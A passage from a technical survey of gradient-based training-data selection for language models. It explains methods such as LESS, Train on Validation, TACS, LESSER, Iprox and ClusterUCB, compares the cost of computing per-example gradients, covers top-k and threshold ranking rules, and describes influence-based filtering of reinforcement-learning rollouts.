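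Saved checkpoints also depend on the data in the warm-up run. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS with six sets of warm-up data, keeping the pool, the target set and the score the same. The top 500 examples from any two runs overlapped by between 7 and 67 per cent, with a median of 42. Models trained on the selected data scored between 57.35 and 62.57 on TyDiQA, compared with 62.25 for training on the full pool. Xia and colleagues found less variation when they repeated LESS with three random warm-up slices per model. The standard deviation on TyDiQA was 0.3, 0.7 or 2.4, depending on the model.

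A developer can reduce the problem by selecting again during training. *ClusterUCB* compares LESS with an earlier method called Dynamic, which recomputes the scores at the start of each of four epochs and selects the top 5 per cent of the pool each time. With Llama-2-7B, Dynamic averaged 38.0 on four tests and LESS averaged 36.3. Most of the difference came from TyDiQA, where Dynamic scored 57.6 and LESS 53.2. Their scores on a set of mathematics problems were almost equal. With Qwen2.5-3B, Dynamic scored 0.5 points higher on TyDiQA and 3.1 points higher on a programming test. Fresher gradients may not be the only cause, because four selections can include up to four times as many different examples as one. *ClusterUCB* also found that groups of examples with similar gradients at the start stayed fairly similar throughout training. The similarities between candidates may therefore change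 more slowly than their scores against the target.

Selecting examples at every step removes the delay. Wang and colleagues compute the gradients of the candidates and of a batch of target examples at the current parameters, with Adam's current state. GREATS and the methods of Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also work this way. This approach needs no warm-up run, and the match applies to the step the model is about to take. However, the developer can choose only from the current batch. The best subset of 128 random examples may match the target much worse than the best subset of 270,000, especially if useful examples are rare. Selecting once from the whole pool gives a wider choice but uses older gradients. The experiments with LESS, GIST and Dynamic don't show whether wider choice or newer gradients matter more when both approaches use the same amount of compute.

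### Training on the target set first

Two recent methods reverse the procedure. They train on the target examples and observe how the model's loss on the pool changes. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, start from the fact that an inner product is symmetric. For a small step,

drop in target loss after a step on example i ≈ η⟨ĝ, g_i⟩ ≈ drop in loss on example i after a step on the target set

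The left-hand side requires a separate training step for each pool example, while the right-hand side requires only one step, on the target set. The developer measures the loss on every pool example before and after that step and doesn't need gradients of individual examples. The symmetry also holds under Adam's rescaling if the preconditioner stays fixed, because of the same identity that lets Wang and colleagues rescale the target instead of the candidates.

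In practice, Jain and colleagues train the model on a random part of the pool for one epoch. They then train a copy of that checkpoint on the target set for one epoch, at a tenth of the learning rate, and score every remaining pool example by the change in its loss. They repeat this for several epochs and average the scores.

Three ways of scoring the changes on individual tokens were tried: the average improvement, the average absolute change, and the average improvement with declines counted as zero. Only the first follows directly from the symmetry argument. A token that becomes less probable after training on the target set has a gradient that opposes the target gradient, but it still raises the average absolute change.

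Short responses cause problems here too, because a gradient averaged over few tokens varies more. Jain and colleagues divide the pool by length into ten groups of equal size and take the same number of top examples from each. This removes the length bias, but it also prevents the selection from favoring short responses when they suit the target.

The ToV experiments used Llama-3-8B, three instruction collections, a pool of 36,864 examples and a target set of 1,024, far more than the nine to 285 target examples used in LESS. Half of each selected set was top-scoring examples and half was random ones. ToV reached a lower loss on held-out target examples than LESS in four of five set-ups, and LESS was slightly better in the fifth. ToV's gain over random selection was sometimes as large as the gain from doubling the amount of selected data.

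ToV still takes its checkpoints from a run on random pool data. Yang and colleagues remove that dependence with a method called TACS, which trains only on the target set. With so few examples, the model could simply memorise them, so TACS limits the training to a small LoRA adapter. It chooses the learning rate and the number of epochs by splitting the target set. A good setting is one for which the gradient on the training part resembles the gradient on the held-out part more than it resembles the gradient on a fixed set of general instructions. The score of a pool example is the fraction of its loss that disappears between the first saved checkpoint θ_1 and the last, θ_T:

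score(i) = (ℓ_i(θ_1) − ℓ_i(θ_T)) / ℓ_i(θ_1)

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. The comparison starts after the first pass because the earliest changes may reflect only the format of the answers.

Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the drop in loss comes from summing the inner products of the example gradient and the target gradient along the whole path. A matching method has reason to use the path of training on the target set, because a subset that matched the target gradient exactly at every step would move the parameters along that same path. Training on a subset that matches less well will drift away from that path.

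Yang and colleagues also analyse the score in a simplified linear model, in which each type of data pulls the parameters towards its own optimum. The inner product is unaffected by any pull at right angles to the target path, and the cosine is unaffected by the strength of the pull. Their score is highest for data whose optimum is the end point of the target path, so it reflects both direction and distance. This result applies to whole types of data and may not hold for single examples.

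With Llama-3.2-3B and four separate pools, TACS averaged 60.9 on TyDiQA, LESS 59.7, ToV 57.5 and random selection 48.1. On MMLU and BBH the methods were within about a point of one another, and none on average beat the base model without fine-tuning, so those two tests are weak evidence of how well each method selects data. A path without pool data can help when some of the pool's labels are wrong. In a separate image recognition experiment where 40 per cent of the pool's labels were wrong, TACS lost much less accuracy than LESS or TracIn, whose checkpoints came from training on the wrong labels.

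The best number of epochs on the target set varied by task. Performance on TyDiQA kept improving up to 64 epochs, while performance on MMLU and BBH hardly changed. A larger LoRA adapter for the target run did not help, and the largest adapters made the selection worse on TyDiQA.

Both methods provide only half of what gradient matching requires. The change in loss after training on the target set estimates a candidate's alignment with the target, but the developer still needs the gradients, or a compressed version of them, to compute the redundancy penalty.

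## Computing the comparisons at affordable cost

Llama-2-7B has 6.74 billion parameters, so each example's gradient contains 6.74 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 13.5 gigabytes, as much as the model itself, and the gradients of 200,000 examples take up 2.7 petabytes. With LoRA, the total falls to 54 terabytes. Then compressing each LoRA gradient to 8,192 numbers, as LESS does, reduces the total to 3.3 gigabytes per checkpoint.

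A developer who only needs alignment scores for one target set can avoid storing gradients by computing each one, taking its inner product with the target gradient and discarding it. Storing them is still useful for computing the redundancy penalty, which compares candidates with one another, and for scoring the pool against later target sets. Either way, the model has to process every example in the pool, which usually takes more resources than storage. Zhang and colleagues calculate that extracting the gradients for LESS takes 97 to 99.7 per cent of the floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed for extraction and final fine-tuning together.

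### Random projection

The compression to 8,192 numbers uses a matrix R of random numbers, with d rows and one column for each entry of the gradient. The entries are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/d, and the developer stores Ru in place of a gradient u. For two gradients u and v,

⟨Ru, Rv⟩ = Σ_r Σ_a Σ_b R_ra R_rb u_a v_b

The product R_ra R_rb averages 1/d when a = b and zero when a ≠ b, because the two entries are then independent. Summing over the d rows therefore gives, on average, the original inner product Σ_a u_a v_a.

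Each row of R gives a separate, very noisy estimate, and combining d of them reduces the error in proportion to 1/√d. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the variance of the result is

(‖u‖² ‖v‖² + ⟨u, v⟩²) / d

For two perpendicular vectors of length one and d = 8,192, the standard deviation is 0.011. The formula does not depend on the number of entries in the original gradient, so a gradient with more entries needs no larger d. Wang and colleagues justify their projection by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which extends the argument to many vectors at once. The required d grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors if all the distances between them are to be preserved to a given relative accuracy.

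Projection also approximately preserves the matching error. Since projection is linear, the average of the projected gradients is the projection of their average, so the developer only has to estimate the squared length of a single vector, g_S − ĝ. For a subset chosen without reference to R, the typical relative error at d = 8,192 is √(2/d), or 1.6 per cent, however many examples the subset contains. A search over subsets, however, tends to find ones whose projected error understates their true error. The lemma gives no useful guarantee for all subsets of 5,000 from a pool of 100,000 at 8,192 dimensions, because the natural logarithm of their number is about 19,800.

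Few studies have tested the effect of the projection dimension. Wang and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 dimensions when selecting data for MMLU, and the best accuracies were 30.0, 30.2, 30.2 and 31.2 per cent respectively. Accuracy was highest with 256 dimensions, but the three smaller projections differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

Projecting one LoRA gradient with a matrix of 8,192 rows takes another 2.2 trillion FLOPs, about 15 per cent of the computation LESS uses for an example at each checkpoint. Developers can avoid most of this work because the structure of a neural network layer's gradient lets them compress it before computing it in full.

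### Scoring without forming the gradients

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix W. For each token τ, the layer receives an input a_τ and produces the output W a_τ. Backpropagation then supplies b_τ, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to W, for an example with T tokens, is

G_i = Σ_τ b_τ a_τᵀ

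Each term is an *outer product*, a matrix formed by multiplying every entry of b_τ by every entry of a_τ. Ordinary training adds these terms over a whole batch in one matrix multiplication and never computes the gradient of a single example. Scoring requires a separate inner product for each example, but the multiplications can be done in several orders. Hu and colleagues compare four methods, writing Ĝ for the layer's part of the target gradient. An example's total score is the sum of its scores over the layers.

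*Direct scoring* forms each G_i and takes its inner product with Ĝ. *Ghost scoring*, the method in GREATS, avoids forming either matrix by using the identity

⟨b aᵀ, b* a*ᵀ⟩ = ⟨b, b*⟩ ⟨a, a*⟩

where b* and a* belong to a token of a target example. This replaces an inner product of two large matrices with two inner products of short vectors, but it has to pair every token of the candidate with every token of every target example. *Per-token scoring*, which Hu and colleagues introduce, first adds up the target examples to form Ĝ and then computes

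score of i = Σ_τ b_τᵀ Ĝ a_τ

so each candidate token meets the target only once. *Compressed scoring* multiplies a_τ and b_τ by small random matrices before taking their outer product, which gives a projected gradient without the full one ever existing.

An example with one token shows that the three exact methods give the same score. Let b = (1, 2), a = (3, 1), b* = (2, 0) and a* = (1, 1). The candidate's gradient has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the target's gradient Ĝ has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Computing their inner product directly gives 6 + 2 = 8. Ghost scoring gives ⟨b, b*⟩⟨a, a*⟩ = 2 × 4 = 8. Per-token scoring computes Ĝa = (8, 0), whose inner product with b is also 8.

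Their computational requirements differ greatly. The next table gives the extra requirements per layer for n candidates and m target examples of T tokens each, with N = n + m. The weight matrix is w × w, and κ is the length of a compressed gradient.

| Method | Operations | Numbers held in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2NTw² + nw² | (n + 1)w² |
| Ghost | 4nmT²w | 2nmT² |
| Per-token | 2NTw² + nTw | w² + nTw |
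| Compressed | of order NTκ, plus (2n + m)κ | (n + 1)κ |

Ghost scoring takes fewer operations than direct scoring only when mT is below roughly w/2. For a layer of width 2,048 and one target example, this means texts of up to about 1,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues measured the time to score eight candidates for Llama-3.2-3B on one A40 graphics processor, in milliseconds per step:

| Method | 512 tokens, 1 target | 512 tokens, 8 targets | 2,048 tokens, 1 target | 8,192 tokens, 1 target |
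|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 414 | 587 | 1,128 | 4,091 |
| Ghost | 73 | 508 | 1,001 | 18,777 |
| Per-token | 251 | 429 | 961 | 3,880 |
| Compressed | 39 | 40 | 106 | 412 |

At 8,192 tokens, per-token scoring was about 5 times faster than ghost scoring on this model, 8 times faster on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 13 times faster on a 360-million-parameter one. Direct scoring took nearly as little time as per-token scoring on long texts, so the main gain there comes from avoiding computation over pairs of tokens. Wang and colleagues independently found the same reordering and apply it to projected vectors. In their tests, the reordered version could handle long texts and large batches on which ghost scoring ran out of memory.

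Compressed scoring uses the fewest resources in every column, but its scores are approximate. Hu and colleagues compressed each layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers and selected data for four target tasks with Llama-3.2-1B. When they used one subset for the whole model, the results on the four tasks were 22.7, 13.7, 13.5 and 9.1 with exact scores, and 22.3, 12.8, 13.8 and 9.0 with compressed scores. These differences are within the noise, although choosing a separate subset for each layer is more sensitive to compression.

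The per-token shortcut works only for alignment scores, because it depends on comparing every candidate with the same Ĝ. The redundancy penalty requires the candidates' full gradients, ghost products for every pair, or compressed gradients, and only compressed gradients are practical for a pool of 200,000 candidates.

In online selection, the developer must score the candidates before knowing which ones to train on. The published code for GREATS runs the forward and backward passes twice, once to score and once to train. Hu and colleagues instead put candidates and target examples in the same batch, keep a_τ and b_τ for every layer until the scores are complete, and then compute weight gradients for the selected examples only. Keeping these values needs little extra memory, because b_τ replaces the layer's stored output, which has the same size and is no longer needed.

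With four of eight examples selected, 512 tokens and one target example, this made a training step 18 per cent longer for the 360-million-parameter model and 8 per cent longer for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. For Llama-3.2-3B the step became 1 per cent shorter, because the time saved on weight gradients exceeded the time spent on scoring. If the developer has to process a batch in parts to fit it in memory, a top-k rule still needs the second pass, because the ranking is incomplete until the last part is scored.

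### Gradients of the output layer alone

All four methods need b_τ, and therefore a backward pass through the model. The exception is the output layer, which converts the final hidden state h_t, the model's internal vector at position t, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. There b_t is simply the prediction error. LESSER uses this layer's gradient in place of the full one:

G_i = Σ_t α_t (p_t − y_t) h_tᵀ

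Here p_t is the vector of predicted probabilities, y_t has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and α_t is the weight of that token in the loss. A forward pass produces every term in the formula. For Llama-2-7B this gradient has 131 million entries, almost as many as the LoRA gradient, so Zhang and colleagues project p_t − y_t to 64 numbers and h_t to 128 before multiplying them, which again gives 8,192 numbers per example.

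On a pool of 197,196 examples, LESSER needed 9.7 times fewer FLOPs than LESS to extract the features. A factor of four comes from using only the original model, where LESS uses four checkpoints, and a factor of 2.4 comes from skipping the backward pass and the larger projection. Zhang and colleagues estimate a larger difference in running time, with 3.2 hours for LESSER and 56.2 for LESS, based on extrapolating from 10,000 examples on one A100. That is a factor of 17.8, or 4.4 if LESS used only one checkpoint. These figures exclude the warm-up training that LESS requires.

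To see how the saving affects performance, they fine-tuned four models on data selected for five tasks, with budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. Across the 60 combinations, the scores for LESSER and LESS differed by an average of 1.3 points, but because the differences went in both directions, LESSER's mean score was only 0.2 points lower. With Llama-2-7B and the smallest budget, for example, LESSER scored 4.4 points lower on TyDiQA and 4.5 points higher on a programming test.

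LESSER scored 2.1 points higher than random selection on average, but more than a third of that margin comes from one combination, in which random selection scored 28.7 per cent on mathematics problems and LESSER scored 73.6. RDS+, which also needs only a forward pass but compares hidden states instead of gradients, was a stronger baseline than random selection. LESSER scored higher than RDS+ on TyDiQA in all 12 combinations, but lower on the mathematics problems in 10 of the 12.

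Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the effect of training. They ranked the pool, divided it into ten equal bins and trained a separate model on the top 500 examples of each. The rank correlation between a bin's position and the loss on the target examples averaged 0.71 for LESSER, 0.89 for LESS and 0.06 for RDS+.

### Why different examples can give similar updates

LESSER and LESS select mostly different examples. With Llama-2-7B and a budget of 5,000 examples, their selections had an average of 352 in common, compared with about 127 expected by chance. Rankings of individual examples by output-layer gradient and by full gradient had a median correlation of 0.52. Adding the upper half of the model's layers raised this only to 0.65, so the ranking depends on layers throughout the network.

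But training uses the average gradient of a batch, so Zhang and colleagues compared the full gradients of batches of 128 examples drawn from each method's selection. Two random batches had a cosine similarity of 0.81 because all batches share a large common component. To remove it, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average gradient of a random batch before comparing. The median cosine with LESS batches was then 0.29 for LESSER, 0.03 for RDS+ and about zero for random selection. Two separate batches from LESS's own selection reached only 0.53, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1.

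Zhang and colleagues also split each example's full score into the part from the output layer and the part from all other layers. The two parts were only weakly correlated, at 0.36, but among the top tenth of examples by output-layer score, the other layers' part was also above average in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. Selecting by the output layer therefore tends to pick examples that also score above average on the other layers, which helps explain the agreement. It makes many errors on individual examples, but averaging over a batch reduces their effect.

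LESSER's gradients describe the model before training, so they become outdated as the model changes. Most of the benefit, however, came while they were still fairly recent. In 80-step runs, LESSER and LESS achieved 84 and 82 per cent of their largest reduction in target loss within the first ten steps, compared with 35 per cent for random selection.

This explanation accounts for the similarity between LESSER and LESS better than it accounts for good performance in general. RDS+ batches had almost no centred similarity to LESS batches, yet RDS+ often produced the better model. The explanation is also incomplete for gradient matching, because the squared distance between two gradients is a sum over layers. The output layer's share is only a lower bound on the full matching error, so a subset that matches the target gradient well in that layer may match it badly in others.

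Zhang and colleagues found that output-layer and full gradients agreed more closely outside ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, where the method selects problems for the model to practise on, 69 per cent of the problems selected in the first round were the same with either kind of gradient, and so was the final accuracy. Scoring a round took 18.1 minutes with output-layer gradients and 63.3 minutes with full gradients. In choosing a teacher model whose answers a smaller model would learn from, both kinds of gradient led to the same choice in all three settings.

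### Smaller proxy models

Taking the gradients from a smaller proxy model also saves computation. A developer fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B could score the pool with Llama-3.2-1B, but the two models may respond differently to the same data. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Iprox, a method that instead builds the proxy from the target model itself.

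Iprox builds a proxy for the full model by replacing each weight matrix W with a product AB of two thinner matrices. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to choose A and B, minimises the error in the weights. In a small test network, this preserved the loss fairly well but quickly scrambled the ranking of examples by influence. Iprox therefore penalises errors more heavily in directions where the layer's inputs are large and where the loss is sensitive to its outputs. It then trains the proxy briefly so that its gradients with respect to A and B agree with the full model's gradient, converted to the same coordinates, while keeping the two models' predictions similar. Building the proxy uses 1 per cent of the pool.

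Computing the influence scores for Llama-3.2-3B with the full model took about 90 minutes on one GH200 processor. It took about 40 minutes with the ready-made 1B model, and 43 to 51 minutes with Iprox, including construction. The table shows the average result on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA after training the 3B model on the selected data.

| Model used for scoring | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B itself | 49.05 |
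| Iprox, 2.5 billion parameters | 48.97 |
| Iprox, 1.8 billion parameters | 47.94 |
| Iprox, 1.3 billion parameters | 47.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.35 |

The largest proxy lost less than 0.1 points while roughly halving the time. The smallest lost 1.5 points and scored only 0.2 points higher than the ready-made model, so building a proxy adds little at that size. The proxy and the ready-made model were closest in size for Qwen3-4B, where a proxy with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 64.2 and the ready-made model with 1.7 billion averaged 63.8. The main comparison doesn't include the spread between runs, so gaps of a few tenths are weak evidence.

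Training the proxy to reproduce the gradients mattered more. Without that stage, the TyDiQA score with the 1.8-billion-parameter proxy fell from 39.8 to 36.4. The input and output layers do not compress well, and Chen, Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's quality drops sharply once the rank of its matrices falls below about 10 per cent of the original.

### Scoring only part of the pool

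*ClusterUCB* keeps the full model but scores fewer examples. It computes one gradient for every pool example after 20 warm-up steps and groups the examples into 150 clusters by the cosine between their gradients. Examples in a cluster should have similar scores, so high scores should be concentrated in a few clusters, but the method has to score some examples to find those clusters.

The search for those clusters is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each draw takes a random unscored example from a cluster and computes its score. After an initial 5 per cent of the draws, spread over all clusters in proportion to their size, the algorithm always draws from the cluster with the highest value of

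mean score so far + standard deviation of the scores so far

A cluster with varied scores gets more draws than one with the same mean score and little variation, because it is more likely to contain very high scores. Once the algorithm has scored 20 per cent of the pool, it selects the highest-scoring examples, up to 5 per cent of the pool.

In a test at one checkpoint, ClusterUCB's bandit search found between 69 and 94 per cent of the examples that a full ranking would have selected, depending on the task. Drawing from random clusters found 19 to 26 per cent. On four tests with Llama-2-7B, LESS averaged 36.8 with ClusterUCB, 0.5 points more than with full scoring. Dynamic, which selects again at each epoch, averaged 37.6 with ClusterUCB, 0.4 points less than with full scoring. Scoring a random fifth of the pool and keeping the best examples gave 34.6 for LESS and 36.6 for Dynamic, so the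 bandit search recovered most or all of what partial scoring would otherwise lose.

ClusterUCB saves less computation than its 20 per cent budget suggests, because clustering already requires a gradient for every example. LESS computes four gradients per example. ClusterUCB computes one for clustering and an average of 0.8 for scoring, which is 55 per cent fewer. With Dynamic, the first round of scoring can reuse the clustering gradients, which raises the saving to 60 per cent. ClusterUCB would save nothing for a method that needs only one checkpoint, since the clustering gradients would be enough to score the whole pool.

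## Ranking by score: top-k and threshold rules

Dropping the redundancy penalty approximates the matching problem with the least compute. The objective becomes a sum of separate alignment scores, so the developer can judge each example without looking at the rest of the subset. The developer can then keep the k highest-scoring examples (the top-k rule) or every example whose score meets a set minimum (the threshold rule).

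### The top-k rule

The top-k rule has three steps:

1. Estimate the target gradient ĝ from the target set.
2. For each of the n candidates, compute the alignment score s_i = ⟨g_i, ĝ⟩.
3. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores and train on them with equal weight.

Once the developer has computed the gradients, the second step takes n inner products. With the 270,000 candidates of LESS and projected gradients of 8,192 numbers each, that is about 2.2 billion multiplications per checkpoint for each target gradient, which a graphics processor completes in a fraction of a second. In the third step, the developer can avoid a full sort by keeping a running list of the best k candidates so far. This takes at most about n log₂ k comparisons, or under four million here.

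The rule maximises the alignment term exactly, but the result can be far from the solution of the full problem. In the five-candidate example, A = (3, 0) and B = (2.5, 0) score highest, but the pair {A, B} has a matching error of 4.06, compared with 0.06 for the best pair, {B, C}.

That error assumes a step size of 1/β, and {A, B} becomes the best pair when the step is short enough. To find out how short, suppose the target loss is exactly quadratic, with the same curvature β = 1 in every direction, and ĝ = (1, 1) is the true target gradient. The smoothness bound is then an equality, and a step of size η on subset S changes the target loss by

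−η⟨g_S, ĝ⟩ + (η²/2)‖g_S‖²

The change in loss is −2.75η + 3.78η² for {A, B} and −2.5η + 1.625η² for {A, C}. The two are equal at a step size of about 0.116. Below that value, {A, B} lowers the loss more than any other pair. Between that value and about 0.73, the best pair is {A, C}, and above 0.73 it is {B, C}. The table gives the change in loss at three step sizes.

| Step size | {A, B} | {A, C} | {B, C} |
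|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.128 | −0.121 | −0.109 |
| 0.5 | −0.430 | −0.844 | −0.805 |
| 1 | +1.031 | −0.875 | −0.969 |

The top-k choice beats the next pair by 6 per cent at the shortest step, but at the longest step it raises the loss by more than the best pair lowers it.

A similar comparison works for large subsets. If the developer exchanges a selected example i for a candidate j, the average gradient changes by (g_j − g_i)/k, and for large k the bound improves when approximately

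⟨g_j, ĝ − βη g_S⟩ > ⟨g_i, ĝ − βη g_S⟩

The best subset therefore consists roughly of the examples that score highest against the target gradient ĝ minus a share of the subset's own gradient g_S. The top-k rule scores examples against ĝ alone. The two rankings agree if βη is tiny, or if g_S points in the same direction as ĝ and does not overshoot it.

Whether g_S points that way depends on the part of each gradient perpendicular to ĝ, which the score ignores because it does not affect the inner product. The perpendicular parts are (1.5, −1.5) for A, (1.25, −1.25) for B and (−1, 1) for C. Those of A and B point the same way, so averaging does not cancel them, while those of B and C almost cancel. In a subset of thousands, unrelated perpendicular parts mostly cancel by chance, since the expected squared length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A perpendicular part that all the examples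 share does not shrink. This is why Hu and colleagues recommend the top-k rule for examples that are not highly correlated, and why near-duplicates at the top of the ranking are so harmful.

The argument that short steps favour the top-k rule is safest for online selection, where the developer scores new candidates at the current parameters before every step. It is weaker for an offline subset, which is used for the whole run. Although fine-tuning steps are usually short, hundreds of them can move the model a long way in a direction that the examples share.

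### Ranking by cosine

Using the cosine as the alignment score changes the order of the five candidates. D = (1, 0.5) rises from fourth place to first, with a cosine of 0.95. A, B and C tie at 0.71, although their inner products range from 2 to 3. With a budget of two, the rule keeps D and one of the tied candidates. The matching error is 1.56 with A, 1.13 with B and 0.31 with C.

All three outcomes are better than {A, B}, because the long gradients of A and B no longer raise their scores. Ignoring length can also hurt, since a candidate with gradient (0.01, 0.01) has a cosine of 1 and would rank first, yet it would add almost nothing to the average. Cosine ranking is therefore most useful when gradient length is a poor measure of a candidate's value, as with the short responses in LESS.

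### Target sets with several tasks

A target set often covers several tasks, and averaging their gradients can hide the differences between them. Suppose the target gradient (1, 1) is the average of two subtask gradients, (2, 0) and (0, 2). A helps only the first subtask and C only the second, but both have the same cosine with the average. The subtasks could also conflict. If their gradients were (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the average would still be (1, 1), but a step on A would raise the loss on the second subtask. If the two gradients were exact opposites, the average would be zero and the ranking would be meaningless.

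LESS avoids this by ranking each candidate by its highest score on any one subtask, because Xia and colleagues want to keep every example that can improve at least one subtask. In the first version of the example, A, B and C each have a cosine of 1 with one of the subtasks, while D's highest cosine is 0.89, so D, which ranked first by average, now ranks below all three.

Using the maximum prevents a subtask from being lost in the average, but it does not guarantee that every subtask gets some data. With a budget of two, the rule may still select A and B, which both serve the first subtask. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their fine-tuning experiments with a round-robin rule, which cycles through the target examples and selects the best remaining candidate for each. In the example, this rule would select C and either A or B.

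Taking the maximum also ignores any harm to the other subtasks, and it is more sensitive to noise because each subtask gradient in LESS comes from at most five examples. With the 57 subjects of MMLU, an irrelevant candidate has 57 chances to score well by chance.

### The threshold rule

The threshold rule keeps every example whose alignment score exceeds a fixed value τ. Zero is the natural choice, because a gradient step on an example with a negative score should raise the target loss. In the five-candidate example, a threshold of zero removes only E. The other four have an average gradient of (1.625, 0.625) and a matching error of 0.53, compared with 0.82 for the whole pool. A stricter threshold would make the match worse. With τ = 1.75, the rule keeps A, B and C and the error is 0.81, and with τ = 2.25, it keeps only A and B. Like the top-k rule, the threshold rule ignores redundancy.

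With a threshold rule, the size of the subset depends on the data. If the threshold is zero, the rule keeps the whole batch when every example has a positive score. When none does, it keeps nothing and training skips that step. The top-k rule always keeps k examples, even when some have negative scores. With a threshold, however, the developer can't fix the amount of training data in advance, and any threshold other than zero needs adjusting as the gradients grow or shrink during training.

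A threshold suits *gradient accumulation*, in which the developer splits a batch into micro-batches that fit in memory, processes them one at a time and adds up their gradients. Whether an example passes depends only on its own score, so the developer can filter each micro-batch and release its memory before starting the next. With a top-k rule, the developer has to score the whole batch before deciding which examples to keep.

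How the micro-batches are combined slightly affects the result. Hu and colleagues average the surviving examples within each micro-batch, then average the micro-batches. Suppose one micro-batch contains A and E, another contains B and C, and only E is filtered out. A then has half the total weight, and B and C have a quarter each. The update is (2.125, 0.5), whereas weighting the three equally would give (1.83, 0.67). In their mathematics experiment, each processor handled micro-batches of two, so an example whose partner was filtered out counted twice as much as one whose partner was kept.

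### Filtering in reinforcement learning

The threshold rule has mainly been used in reinforcement learning, where the model, or *policy*, generates the responses it is trained on, called *rollouts*. A reward function scores each rollout, and training makes the rollout more probable if its reward is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. The difference between the actual and expected reward is the *advantage*, which the training algorithm has to estimate. The pool of examples changes every round because the updated model generates new rollouts.

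Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, introduced *iterative influence-based filtering* (IIF) for PPO, a widely used algorithm that takes many gradient steps on each round of rollouts while limiting how far they can change the policy. They needed a target function whose gradient shows which records help the model earn more reward. Raw rewards vary too much from one run to the next, so they chose

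f(θ) = average of Â(s, a) log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and Â is the estimated advantage. A step that increases f makes better-than-average actions more likely. IIF computes the average over the rollouts of the current round, so it needs no separate target set. It scores every record once, using the parameters from the start of the round. It then drops some or all of the records with negative scores and runs PPO on the rest.

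The target gradient in IIF is close to the average of the candidates' gradients, so the unfiltered round would match it almost exactly. IIF therefore does not select records to minimise the matching error. It removes records whose gradients oppose the target and relies on the errors of individual records cancelling out in the average.

Results from FrozenLake, a small grid game, support this reading. Hu, Wu and colleagues estimated the true advantages by playing the game out many times from each position. Compared with these estimates, many of the lowest-scoring records had advantages with the wrong sign and large errors, so training on them would have reinforced bad moves or discouraged good ones.

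Hu, Wu and colleagues tested IIF in six simulated environments, including grid navigation, driving and walking. It needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds than standard PPO to match PPO's performance, and its final performance was higher in almost every environment. Dropping a similar share of records at random did significantly worse than standard PPO, so the gain did not come from using less data. Removing every negative record was often worse than removing only some of them, and they suggest this is because the influences of separate records do not simply add up. They report results for the share that worked best in each environment, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

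IIF also sped up training the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B to produce less toxic text. The filter removed about half of the rollouts, and the model overtook standard training in less than half as many rounds. Together, these reductions cut the running time to about a quarter of that of standard training.

A record's score from a single round can still differ from its long-run effect. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records in a simulated moon landing that stabilised the lander and improved later behaviour despite having negative scores within the round. One-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode. RL-IF corrects for this by tracking a record's effect through later training. Removing the record shifts the parameters slightly, and to first order, each later step multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning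 rate and H is the Hessian of the training loss. After the last step, RL-IF takes the inner product of the resulting shift with the target gradient. It can also include how removing the record changes the rollouts the model generates later, but this made almost no difference.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records, retrained over two rounds and compared the actual effect with the sum of the scores. In two simulations of walking and running, the rank correlation was 0.06 and 0.14 for one-round scores, and 0.19 and 0.22 for RL-IF scores. Even the RL-IF scores are only weakly correlated with the effect of removing a group, but RINSE, a filter based on them, outperformed both standard PPO and one-round filtering, including in a detoxification task.

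### Reward or training loss as the target

Hu and colleagues, in *Dr. Post-Training*, returned to the detoxification of GPT-Neo-2.7B to test which target gradient works best. In each of 110 rounds, the model continued 256 prompts with up to 30 tokens each, and a hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. PPO made four passes over these continuations in mini-batches of four, which allows up to 256 updates per round. A second classifier, not used in training, measured toxicity on 500 other prompts.

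IIF scored the rollouts once per round. A second filter rescored them at every update and dropped those with negative scores. A third, which selected rollouts separately for each layer, did about as well in the end. Every filter computed the target gradient only once per round, so rescoring at every update tracked changes in the rollouts' gradients but not in the target gradient.

Hu and colleagues varied both the target rollouts and the target function. The rollouts were either the training rollouts themselves or new ones on held-out prompts, and the function was either the expected reward or PPO's own training loss. The next table shows the final toxicity percentages with the second filter. Standard PPO ended at 7.0%.

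| Target rollouts | Expected reward | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| New, on held-out prompts | 0.8 | 8.0 |

The choice of target function mattered far more than the choice of rollouts, although new rollouts made training faster at first. With the reward as target, the second filter needed a quarter to a third as many steps as standard PPO to reach the reward PPO had at step 80. IIF needed a third to a half as many. With held-out prompts, it ended at a toxicity of 1.7. With the training loss as target, the filters also sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared by the end. Toxicity was also far lower with the reward-based filters than with standard PPO when measured by three other classifiers.

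This is probably because the training loss adds little information to what PPO already uses. Its gradient depends on advantages estimated by a separate value network, a penalty for departing from the original model, and the value network's own loss. Rollouts whose gradients align with it therefore match PPO's usual update, including its errors. If rollouts are harmful because their advantage estimates are wrong, as in FrozenLake, a target built from the same kind of estimates will miss many harmful rollouts. The reward-based target uses the classifier's scores directly, standardised over the target rollouts. These scores are noisy, but they estimate the quantity the developer wants to increase.

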